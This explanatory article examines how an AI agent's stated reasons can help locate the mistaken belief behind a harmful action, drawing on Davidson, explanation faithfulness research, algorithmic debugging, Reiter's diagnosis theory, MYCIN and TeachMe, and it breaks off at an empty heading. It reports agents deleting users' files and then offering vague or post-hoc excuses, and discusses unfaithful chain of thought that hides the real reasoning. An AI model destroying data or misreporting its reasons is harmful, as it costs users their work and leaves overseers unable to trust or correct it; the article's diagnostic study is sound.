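# Using stated reasons to locate the mistaken belief behind a bad action

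## What it means to trace a bad action to a mistaken belief

People can usually give a reason for doing something wrong, and so can many machines. Tracing a bad action to a mistaken belief means using that reason to find the false belief behind the action, so that someone can correct it without changing anything else. A bad action here is any output that is wrong by a known standard, such as a false answer, a losing move in a game or a harmful step by software. A stated reason is any explanation given before, during or after the action.

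Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared disk. The agent deletes a folder called `tmp_march`, which contained the only copy of an employee's survey data. When the employee asks why, the agent replies that the folder held only temporary files.

The agent's reply fits several different faults. The most obvious is a false belief about the contents, and that may well be the right diagnosis. But perhaps the agent was unsure about the contents and falsely believed that last night's backup would cover any slip. Perhaps it wrongly believed that a request to free space gave it permission to clear other people's folders. Or it may have reasoned badly from true beliefs, opening five files, finding that they were temporary, and concluding that all four hundred were. In that last case, the belief about the contents is still false, but it results from a bad habit of inference that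 would remain after the belief was corrected.

A bad action can also result from a missing belief. In September 2026, InternetUA reported in *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something") a developer's account of how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 working files while clearing out a test copy. The test copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's own files, and the agent did not recognise this. An agent can make that mistake without saying anything false about temporary files.

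The fault may also lie in the goal. If the agent aims only to free as many gigabytes as it can, learning the truth about the survey data gives it no reason to stop.

### Beliefs, goals and actions

All of this assumes the everyday account of action, that people act because they want something and believe the action will help them get it. The standard modern version is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson's "primary reason" for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a duty, even a passing whim) with a belief that this action is of that kind. For the agent, these might be the goal of clearing out disposable files and the belief that deleting `tmp_march` would do that.

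Davidson noticed that people rarely state both the belief and the goal behind an action, because a listener can normally infer the one left out. "It held only temporary files" gives the belief but not the goal. Most listeners will assume a sensible goal, such as saving space without losing anyone's work. If the agent's actual goal was different, the diagnosis has already gone wrong before anyone checks the facts.

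Davidson also pointed out that one action has many descriptions. Someone who flips a switch to turn on the light may also alert a prowler, and the wish for light explains the flipping but not the alerting. Deleting `tmp_march` and destroying the survey data were likewise one act. The agent's wish to clean up explains the deletion, but the survey data was destroyed because the agent was mistaken or ignorant about what it was deleting.

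False beliefs explain actions as well as true ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* works through the standard literary case, Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justified the murder. The reason that moved Othello was her supposed infidelity, which never happened, but the fact that explains the killing is his belief that it did. The agent's reply has the same form as Othello's reason. It is a claim about files, so whoever diagnoses the action has to convert it into a claim about what the agent believed.

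That conversion is risky because someone can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, but for a different reason. This distinction is central to Davidson's paper. An agent may have believed that `tmp_march` held temporary files, for example, but deleted it because it was the largest folder on the disk. Davidson holds that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing that consensus. People can also be sincere but mistaken about why they acted. In one of Davidson's examples, a person poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive caused the act.

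Davidson accepted that causing an action isn't quite enough to make something the agent's reason for it. Speaks's (2004) lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discuss Davidson's best-known problem case. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The belief helped to cause the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. This is a serious puzzle for a theory of intentional action, but it matters less for diagnosis, since without the belief he would presumably have held on. A weaker notion is therefore enough for diagnosis. A belief is *operative* if the action would have been different had the belief been different.

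### Four links between a reason and a repair

To get from "it held only temporary files" to a repair that works, four things have to be true:

1. The agent stated the belief.
2. The belief was operative.
3. The evidence singles out that belief as the false one.
4. Correcting the belief corrects what the agent does later.

Each of these can fail while the others look fine.

Agents sometimes explain a bad action without stating a belief. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* that a developer asked an agent for a backup, and the agent apparently mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced copy, deleted it and wrote "Sorry, typo". If that account is right, the belief that mattered was about where a file path led, and the word "typo" doesn't reveal it. Another agent blamed "my own carelessness" after deleting a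 law professor's lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Carelessness may be a fair description, but it isn't a belief that anyone can check and correct. If the agent that deleted `tmp_march` had only apologised, its colleagues would have had no stated belief to check.

The agent may also state a belief that it does hold but that made no difference to its action. If its instructions were to keep deleting the largest folder until the disk was half empty, it would have deleted `tmp_march` even if someone had told it about the survey data. A more awkward case arises when the agent believes both that the files are temporary and that a backup exists, and either belief alone would have been enough for it to delete them. Changing only one belief would not prevent the deletion, so neither is operative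 by itself, although together they account for it.

Singling out the false belief can be hard. Suppose the agent's log contains this argument: a nightly script writes only temporary files to `tmp_march`, nobody else has written to the folder, and therefore it holds only temporary files. But the folder also held survey data, so the conclusion is false. If the inference is sound, at least one premise is false too, but losing the data doesn't show which. Maybe someone changed the script, or maybe the colleague put the data there by hand. Someone has to investigate, and the logic of diagnosis gives formal conditions for when the search can end at a single belief.

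The philosopher Donald Davidson held that there is "no assigning beliefs to a person one by one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*), because each belief makes sense only together with others and with the person's goals. Someone who believes that a file is temporary, for example, also believes something about who will need it later and what deletion does. This seems right as a warning against reading beliefs off single sentences. It doesn't rule out localisation, which means singling out one belief, rule or step as the source of an error, since people can find out that a colleague was wrong about one folder without a complete theory of the colleague's mind.

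A correction can fail even when the mistaken belief has been correctly identified. An engineer tells the agent that `tmp_march` held survey data, the agent accepts this, and a week later it deletes `tmp_april` for the same reason. The correction can also be too broad, so that the agent will no longer delete anything. A *targeted* correction changes the identified belief and leaves the agent's other beliefs and abilities as they were.

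### What a language model is, and what it could believe

Agents like this one run on language models, which are programs that take in a text, compute which piece of text is likely to come next, add a piece and repeat. When a model has access to a command line, some of what it writes runs as commands, so it can delete folders.

The program is an artificial neural network, which amounts to a very long series of arithmetic operations on tables of numbers. The glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines three terms for describing it. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. The *activations* are the values that flow through the network on a given input, so they change with the request. The *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes while reasoning towards its answer, and people can read it.

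Nobody can open a model's weights and find a sentence about `tmp_march`, and researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to say a model has beliefs at all. To make the question testable, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for consistent answers to related questions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on a stricter proposal, which requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and does not accept a single verbal report as sufficient.

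These tests have enough in common to give a working definition of a belief as a proposition that a system treats as true when it answers and acts. By that standard, the agent believes `tmp_march` is disposable if it says so when asked and also omits the folder when asked to list data worth backing up.

The difference between weights and activations matters for correcting a mistaken belief. A general belief that folders with "tmp" in their names are disposable could be stored in the weights through training. The belief that `tmp_march` is one of those folders comes from the text the model has just processed. A sentence in the conversation may correct what the agent believes about `tmp_march`, but the correction lasts only while that sentence stays in the model's input. To change the general belief for every future conversation, an engineer would have to alter the weights or attach a standing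 instruction.

### Convincing reasons and accurate ones

"It held only temporary files" is exactly what a sensible administrator would say after deleting a folder. That makes the reply convincing, and being convincing is a different property from being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction in the form that most later work uses. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. (Some researchers also call a text "faithful" when it sticks to what the user supplied, a separate idea, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out.)

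Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation which is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An engineer who trusts such an explanation corrects a belief that played no part in the action and thinks the fault is fixed, whereas an implausible reason would at least have prompted her to keep looking. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, which is a reason to expect this problem from them in particular.

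Careful reading can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. This is rather encouraging for diagnosis, because the agent's stated reason can omit most of what went on inside the model and still be useful, provided it includes the belief that led to the bad action.

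It also matters when the model states its reason. Each piece of text a model writes becomes input for the next, so a line in the chain of thought about temporary files can influence the command that follows it. An explanation the agent writes after the deletion cannot have caused it. The model generates that explanation from a transcript that by then shows that the folder is missing and a colleague is unhappy. The explanation could still be accurate, as a person's recollection can be, but Davidson remarked that what people see in hindsight as *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time.

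A reason stated before an action may still not have influenced it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the model's answer is already determined before the chain of thought begins. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought that works as computation from chain of thought that works as rationalisation. An attentive reader can catch a rationalisation whose premises are true but don't support the conclusion, but one with false premises that fit the conclusion looks just like a mistaken belief. If the agent was going to delete `tmp_march` before it wrote anything, then it made up the reason "only temporary files", and an engineer who corrects that claim may get a different excuse next time.

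The chain of thought can also leave things out, and this may be getting worse. The leading models still write their reasoning as text, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra model can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. The belief behind a bad action might then never appear in writing.

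### Why a located belief is worth having

When all four links hold, a small correction can be enough to prevent the bad action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sam, who orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petrol and ice, and reasonably takes it for his drink. Telling him that the glass contains petrol is enough to save him, because there is nothing wrong with his reasoning or his desire for gin.

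An engineer who cannot tell which belief was at fault can only use less precise fixes. She can put `tmp_march` off limits, which leaves `tmp_april` unprotected, or she can forbid all deletion and lose the help she wanted from the agent. She could also train the model only on the judgement that this deletion was wrong, but that doesn't specify whether a belief, an inference or a goal should change, and training might alter any of them. This is part of why beliefs appeal to developers. Smolin and Wilder suggest that training could use beliefs to shape the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour directly, which supervising outputs alone cannot do.

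The more general a mistaken belief is, the more bad actions correcting it can prevent. If the agent was wrong only in believing that `tmp_march` was disposable, correcting that belief protects one folder. If it believed that any folder with "tmp" in its name was disposable, the same effort also protects `tmp_april`. Training that correction into the model's weights would also protect similar folders belonging to the model's other users.

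## When a record of reasons can single out one false belief

When the agent deleted `tmp_march`, it expected to lose nothing of value because it believed that the nightly script writes only temporary files, that nobody else had put anything in the folder, and that the folder's access log was complete. Once the survey data is gone, it is easy to see that at least one of these beliefs is false, but harder to tell which, because the loss would look the same whichever one it was.

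### One failed prediction, several suspects

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his view that a hypothesis predicts nothing alone. A physicist has to combine it with other theories, including theories about the instruments, so a failed prediction counts against the whole group. One of his examples was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment found the reverse, but Duhem denied that this refuted the theory, because physicists could have kept it and changed some assumption about how water acts on the particles.

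The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none could give up the belief about the houses, or she could conclude that she is on another street or is wrong about what brick looks like. Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, because the evidence doesn't determine which belief to give up.

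How much underdetermination matters is disputed. An editorial introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarizes Larry Laudan's view as being that underdetermination is either "true but innocuous or dramatic and false". Even the innocuous version can complicate diagnosis, but more evidence can often resolve the problem. For example, the engineer can read the script or ask the colleague how the survey data got there.

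The problem is worse when the agent's goals are also unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divided an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. Many different pairs produce identical behaviour. A flawless planner fits any behaviour if the reward is for doing exactly what the agent did. A planner that always does the worst thing possible fits equally well if that reward is reversed. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help, because these absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit. So the deletion alone can't show whether the agent valued the survey data and made a mistake, or never cared about it.

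Stated reasons narrow everything the agent might have believed to a short list. They may include the goal, and they often include intermediate conclusions that a person can check separately. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies, because giving a reason is also behaviour and an indifferent agent could write the same words. Using stated reasons therefore requires assuming some reliable connection between the words and what produced the action. The classic methods of diagnosis assume a perfect connection, so they show what stated reasons could do at best.

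### Searching a tree of intermediate results

In 1982 the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro proposed a way to find the faulty part of a program without reading the program. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes the method. After a wrong answer, the debugger reruns the computation and builds a tree of intermediate results. The wrong answer is at the root, and each result's children are the results it was computed from. The debugger then shows individual results to an *oracle*, usually the programmer, who judges whether each is right.

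A step that works correctly can still produce a wrong result if its inputs are wrong. A step is faulty when its result is wrong but none of its inputs are. Every tree with a wrong answer at the root contains at least one such step. You can find one by starting at the root and moving down to a wrong input whenever there is one. Because the tree is finite, the search must end, and it ends at a wrong result with no wrong inputs.

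Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, give a small example, a program that should sort a list of numbers but turns `[1,3]` into `[3,1]`. It sorts the tail of the list and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The programmer judges four results:

- Sorting `[1,3]` gives `[3,1]`: wrong.
  - Sorting `[3]` gives `[3]`: right.
  - Inserting 1 into `[3]` gives `[3,1]`: wrong.
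    - Inserting 1 into an empty list gives `[1]`: right.

Inserting 1 into `[3]` gave a wrong result even though the result it relied on was right, so the fault is in the rule for inserting a number into a non-empty list. That rule puts the new number first if it is greater than or equal to the number already there, but it should do so if the new number is less than or equal. The error works like a single false belief about order, and four yes-or-no answers were enough to find it.

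The same search works on the agent's argument about `tmp_march`, provided the record shows how the agent actually reached its conclusion. Suppose the agent inferred that nobody else had written to the folder because an access log showed no other writers. The engineer judges "it holds only temporary files" wrong, "the script writes only temporary files" right, "nobody else has written to it" wrong, and "the access log shows no other writers" right. The fault is therefore in the step from the access log to the claim about the folder. The access log covers only seven days, and the survey data was older. The agent had falsely assumed, without writing it down, that the log covered the folder's whole history. The search found the faulty step, but a person still had to work out which belief that step depended on. Caballero and colleagues describe a similar limit in software, where the debugger identifies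 a whole routine and the programmer has to find the mistake inside it.

The number of questions depends on the order in which the debugger asks them. If the programmer says a result is right, the debugger can discard it and everything beneath it, and if she says it is wrong, the debugger can discard everything else. Using Shapiro's "divide and query" strategy, the debugger therefore asks about a result whose branch contains roughly half of the remaining steps. In the favourable case, each answer halves the number of possible faulty steps, so six questions reduce 64 steps to one, and doubling the number of steps adds one question.

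Real trees don't always divide evenly. Insa and Silva tested 28 programs, treating each step in turn as the faulty one. With Shapiro's strategy, a program with 62 steps needed about 6 questions on average, but one with 127 steps needed about 24, where perfect halving would need about 7. Their own improved strategy reduced the 24 to about 16. The likely reason is the shape of the tree. If a conclusion rests directly on 63 separate facts, each answer of "right" rules out only one of them, whatever the order of the questions.

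The oracle is a more serious limit. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that produced a single question more than 1,400 lines long during work on a compiler. They report that most of these debuggers can't handle programs that read files or databases, because the user needs to know what the file or database contained at the time. An engineer investigating `tmp_march` has this problem because the agent has deleted the evidence. By 2017 the technique still hadn't moved from universities into industry.

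### Stored justifications and rival diagnoses

Shapiro's method reconstructs the reasons after a failure, while a *truth maintenance system*, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, records them as the program runs. Whenever the program derives a belief, the system stores a justification, which lists the beliefs used to derive it. If the program infers C from A and B, the entry for C lists A and B. The entries for A and B list their own justifications, and so on down to assumptions the program adopted without deriving.

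A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The system might believe that nobody else has written to the folder only as long as it has no record of another writer. If it finds one, it withdraws the belief, along with every conclusion that has no other support. An agent might think a deletion is safe both because the files are temporary and because a backup exists. If the system withdraws the claim that the files are temporary, it keeps the conclusion because the backup still supports it, and the stored justifications show this.

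When two beliefs contradict each other, the system can trace both back to their assumptions. At least one of those assumptions must be given up, and beliefs outside the trace can be ruled out as the cause of the contradiction. But the trace may include several assumptions, and the justifications don't show which of them is false.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, worked out exactly which possibilities such evidence leaves open. His subject was machines with faulty components, but the logic carries over if "this component works" becomes "this belief is true". A *conflict* is then a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, given the observations. A *diagnosis* is a set of beliefs whose falsity would be consistent with every observation while all the other beliefs stay true, and which includes no belief unnecessarily. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly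 the sets that contain at least one member of every conflict and have no member to spare. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that his procedure for computing them could miss some, and corrected it.)

Suppose the agent has now deleted both `tmp_march` and `tmp_april`, and each deletion destroyed somebody's data. Three beliefs were involved:

- A: the script that fills `tmp_march` writes only temporary files.
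- B: only scripts write to folders with "tmp" in their names.
- C: the script that fills `tmp_april` writes only temporary files.

The agent relied on A and B for the March deletion and on B and C for the April one, so the conflicts are {A,B} and {B,C}. B could be false because people keep their own files in these folders, which would explain both losses. A and C could also both be false because both scripts write things worth keeping, which would explain both losses too. The only two diagnoses are therefore {B} and {A,C}. The set {A,B} also covers both conflicts, but it isn't minimal because B covers them without A. {A,C} is larger than {B} but still minimal, because neither A nor C alone could explain both losses.

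Checking A may settle whether B is false. If the March script writes only temporary files, then B must be false, because {A,B} contains at least one false belief. If A is false, that explains the March loss, but the April loss still requires B or C to be false, so B could be false too. Reiter's result implies that the search can end with certainty at one belief only if the observations, together with whatever someone has verified, contradict that belief without relying on any unverified belief.

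When the list of diagnoses is longer, the checks should be chosen with some care. *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs* (2014), on finding faults in a type of logic program, describes a strategy that favors questions that will eliminate half of the remaining diagnoses whatever the answer. In the worst case, this strategy still takes as many questions as there are diagnoses.

An engineer who can't check anything further may reasonably guess that B is false, since one false belief is usually more likely than two. If each of the three beliefs had an independent 10% chance of being false, the two losses would raise the probability that B is false to about 92%. But A and C may be either both true or both false, perhaps because the same person wrote both scripts. If the chance that both are false is 10%, the probability that B is false is only about 53%. Preferring the explanation with fewer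 false beliefs assumes that the errors are independent, but an agent's beliefs often have a common source.

### When the stated reasons are unreliable

Everything so far depends on the record being accurate. It is fair to assume this for some systems, such as TEIRESIAS, a 1970s program that explained a medical program's conclusions by tracing the rules that had produced them. But a language model's explanation may mention beliefs that didn't affect its action and omit the one that did. The explanation can still be useful evidence, and a simple calculation shows how useful.

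Suppose an engineer has a list of *k* beliefs. Exactly one was operative, and she has no reason yet to favour any of them. The agent's explanation mentions a belief with probability *m* if it was operative and with probability *f* if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mentioned belief was operative is

*m* / (*m* + (*k* − 1)*f*).

With five beliefs and a hundred bad actions, "it held only temporary files" would be the operative belief in about 20 cases. A talkative agent with *m* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 mentions it in 16 of those 20 cases and in 16 of the other 80, so half of its mentions are correct. A reticent agent with *m* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05 mentions it in only 5 of the 20 cases and in 4 of the other 80, so five of its nine mentions are correct (0.56). An explanation that seldom names the cause can therefore still be informative when it does. For a given number of candidate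 beliefs, the share of correct mentions depends on the ratio of *m* to *f*, which is 4 for the talkative agent and 5 for the reticent one.

But the reticent agent's advantage is small and depends on what else the explanation contains. The table gives, for three situations, the probability that a belief was operative. Before any explanation, that probability is 0.20.

| Agent | Explanation mentions the belief | Explanation mentions only that belief | Explanation omits the belief |
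| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkative (*m* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Reticent (*m* = 0.25, *f* = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The middle column also depends on the assumption that mentioning one belief doesn't make the agent more or less likely to mention another. On that assumption, a lone reason from the talkative agent is better evidence than a lone reason from the reticent one, because the talkative agent would probably have mentioned the real cause if it had been something else. When the reticent agent doesn't mention a belief, that is very weak evidence that the belief wasn't the cause.

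Several other assumptions could fail. The operative belief may not be on the engineer's list, as with the agent that never wrote down its belief about the access log. Two beliefs may each have been sufficient for the action, so that there is no single operative belief. The engineer also needs values for *m* and *f*. Researchers have measured how often language models mention some known influences on their answers, but rates from one kind of task may not hold for another.

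The assumption I'd expect to fail most often is that *f* is the same for every belief. 

An odd or embarrassing reason can be much better evidence than a convincing one, because an agent is less likely to give it when it made no difference. "It held only temporary files" is what a sensible administrator would say, so an agent might say it half the time even when it made no difference. With *m* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, mentioning it raises the probability that it mattered only from 0.20 to 0.29. Few agents would offer an untidy folder name as an excuse for deleting the folder. If an agent does give that reason and *f* is 0.01, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.86, even with *m* at 0.25.

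Ordinary investigation makes unreliable reasons more useful by shortening the list of candidate beliefs. If the engineer can show that three of the five beliefs made no difference, perhaps because the agent took the same action in tests without them, *k* falls to 2. The probability that a mentioned belief is the operative one is then 0.80 for the talkative agent and 0.83 for the reticent one. She still has to check whether that belief is false, since the agent can draw a wrong inference from a true belief.

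### Whether the smallest revision is the right one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that when several revisions would fit the evidence, people are strongly disposed to choose the one that changes least. The most influential formal theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, also favours keeping as many old beliefs as possible.

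The history of astronomy gives mixed support for this policy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets. That led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit did not fit either, they tried the same small revision and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein developed the general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. The two revisions were about equally small, so astronomers could not have used their size to tell which was right.

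People don't seem to follow the policy very closely either. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) gave 62 participants short puzzles. In one, worried people find it difficult to concentrate and Alice was worried, but she did not find it difficult to concentrate. The researchers counted giving up "Alice was worried" as the minimal revision, because giving up the general rule also affects conclusions about other people. Participants still blamed the rule in 416 of the 499 explanations (83%) that the researchers could classify.

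In a second experiment, Vasileiou and Yeoh gave 60 other participants an explanation, told them it came from a trustworthy source, and asked how they would revise their beliefs. Of 313 classifiable responses, 289 (92%) went beyond the minimum. This is weaker evidence against small revisions than it seems, because the explanations all described exceptions to the general rule, for example that people with good coping strategies may concentrate despite being worried. Anyone who accepted such an explanation had a good reason to change the rule but no particular reason to doubt that Alice was worried. The experiment shows fairly clearly that people revise the belief an explanation points to, but it can't show that their revisions were improvements, since the puzzles had no correct answer.

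Larger revisions can also discard true beliefs. In another of Vasileiou and Yeoh's examples, someone believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. She then learns that Charlie sleeps well, thanks to a coping strategy. If she abandons the rule altogether, she loses her reason for thinking that Diana has insomnia, although she has learned nothing about Diana.

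If the agent's real mistake was B, it should learn that people sometimes keep their own files in "tmp" folders, and check who created the files before deleting them. Revising only its belief about `tmp_march` would be too small a correction, and refusing to delete anything would be too large.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) offers a standard for corrections based on action rather than size. In its formal account, a user can correct an agent's false beliefs so that the agent finds a plan that achieves its goal. The user's knowledge is treated as the truth, so the user has much the same role as Shapiro's oracle. If the goal is to free up space without losing anyone's work, a correction that covers only `tmp_march` fails this standard as soon as the agent reaches the next folder.

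## Systems built so that their stated reasons produce their answers

Some programs explain an answer by printing the steps that produced it. Others must find explanations before they can answer, and they choose the answer with the best explanation. In both kinds of program, a stated belief usually did help produce the answer, so the remaining task is to find the false belief and correct it.

### A fault with no false belief in it

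MYCIN, the medical program whose conclusions TEIRESIAS explained, named the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. It reasoned with if-then rules from medical experts. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session in which an expert used TEIRESIAS to fix MYCIN.

The patient had bacteria in the bloodstream, and MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said the list should have included a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas* and displayed the rule behind that conclusion, Rule 184. This rule applies when the organism's category (roughly, its family) is unknown and the organism is a rod-shaped, gram-negative bacterium that can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN then treats these facts as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*, with a strength of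 0.3 out of 1.

The expert's answers narrowed the search in four steps:

1. Rule 184 was correct, but it should not have applied to this patient.
2. The condition that should have failed was the one about the unknown category. MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this. The expert judged both of them correct and agreed that neither applied here.
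4. A rule was therefore missing.

The expert typed in a new rule: if the infection is in the bloodstream and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compared this with similar rules and found that most also include where the organism entered the body, so the expert agreed to add the condition that it had entered through the gut. When MYCIN reran the case, it no longer listed *Pseudomonas*. It also listed both missing bacteria, because another rule could now infer them from the Enterobacteriaceae category.

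The search resembles Shapiro's algorithmic debugging, with the expert as the oracle, but it ended at a missing rule rather than a false belief. Every rule on the screen was correct, and MYCIN had indeed not determined the category. An explanation can't list a rule that doesn't exist, so the expert found the gap only by knowing what MYCIN should have concluded. Davis saw no easy way for a program to use its own rules alone to discover what it is missing.

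This was an easy case because Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and he acknowledges that the example works well for that reason. He is also listed in the program's log as the author of the replacement rule, so the expert who traced the fault apparently knew in advance what was missing. The session also doesn't show that the repair would help other patients. TEIRESIAS took the condition about the gut from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the new rule would work here but may have made it too narrow for others.

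### Teaching a language model about pennies

A language model has no list of rules to print. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, got round this by making a model choose its answers by way of explanations. Their system, TeachMe, relied on Entailer, a model trained to write premises that support a given statement. It answered a question as follows:

1. It turned each possible answer into a statement, such as "a magnet can attract a penny".
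2. Entailer wrote a few premises from which the statement would follow.
3. TeachMe asked the model whether each premise was true, and threw out the explanation if the model rejected any of them.
4. It scored the remaining explanations and gave the answer with the highest-scoring one.

Here, the model counts as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. The explanation constrains the answer, because an answer without acceptable premises can't be chosen. But the explanation is less complete than MYCIN's, since the scores come from the model's weights and nobody can read the reasons for them.

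In the paper's main example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers that it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe accepts this but still gives the wrong answer, now on the premise that magnets attract copper. The user marks that premise as false, and TeachMe then concludes that a magnet cannot attract a penny.

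The first correction removed a false belief from the explanation but didn't change the answer. Someone who stopped there would have thought the fault was fixed. The other false belief appeared only on a second attempt at the question, which is a good reason to rerun the system after every correction.

TeachMe stores both of the user's statements in a memory and leaves the model's weights alone. For each new question, it retrieves up to five stored sentences that share words with the question, adds them to the model's input and tries explanations that start from each of them. When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the sentence about magnets and copper and gets the answer right. (It stores whatever the user tells it, true or not. American pennies have been mostly zinc since 1982, and British ones have been copper-plated steel since 1992, which magnets do attract.)

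### What the simulated teacher left out

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated teacher on two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about elementary science. After the teacher responded to TeachMe's wrong answers on training questions, accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set and from 73.6% to 75.9% on the other.

These gains are weak evidence that TeachMe's explanations help locate mistaken beliefs, because the simulated teacher never looked at the explanations. Whenever an answer was wrong, the teacher added the most important fact from the answer key's explanation to the memory. It didn't identify a false belief, and it would have added the same fact whatever explanation TeachMe had given. The new questions also often depended on the same facts as the training questions, so TeachMe may simply have been looking up facts from the answer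 key.

The corrections weren't well targeted either. On the first set, 74 of the 500 test answers changed from wrong to right, but the overall score rose by only 22 answers, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. The researchers examined 50 of the improved answers and found that 12 had come from irrelevant facts and incoherent explanations that happened to favour the right option.

The experiment with real people is more relevant to the question, though it was small. Eight users from the researchers' institute each corrected TeachMe on five questions it had got wrong, which took 19 minutes on average. Its score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of those seven, a user had taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. TeachMe retrieved this true but irrelevant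 fact for a question about gills and switched its answer from salmon to penguins.

The users' actions are more informative than the scores. Only 12% marked a stated fact as false, while 61% supplied a fact that TeachMe hadn't used. These figures somewhat exaggerate the role of missing beliefs, because stating a true fact can correct a false one, as with the copper penny. Still, users seem to have spent more effort adding missing facts than rejecting stated ones, which fits the MYCIN session.

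The system also has to find a stored correction and use it when it answers. In 27 of the 50 failures that the researchers sampled from the simulated experiment, the fact TeachMe needed was in its memory but the search didn't find it. Newer systems can fail even when the search succeeds. *MemFail* (2026) describes a model that retrieved a rule with a seven-year threshold, quoted it for a case that met the threshold, and still answered "Probably — but not guaranteed."

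*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could correct an error when a user pointed it out without giving the right answer, after the earlier conversation had been compressed into a short memory. Models could often recover if the memory had kept the source material. Without it, they repeated the error, and switching to a stronger model didn't help. So a system that saves its conclusions but discards its reasons may be very hard to correct later. Some researchers instead try to remove false beliefs from the model's weights, as in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025).

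### Contradictions without a teacher

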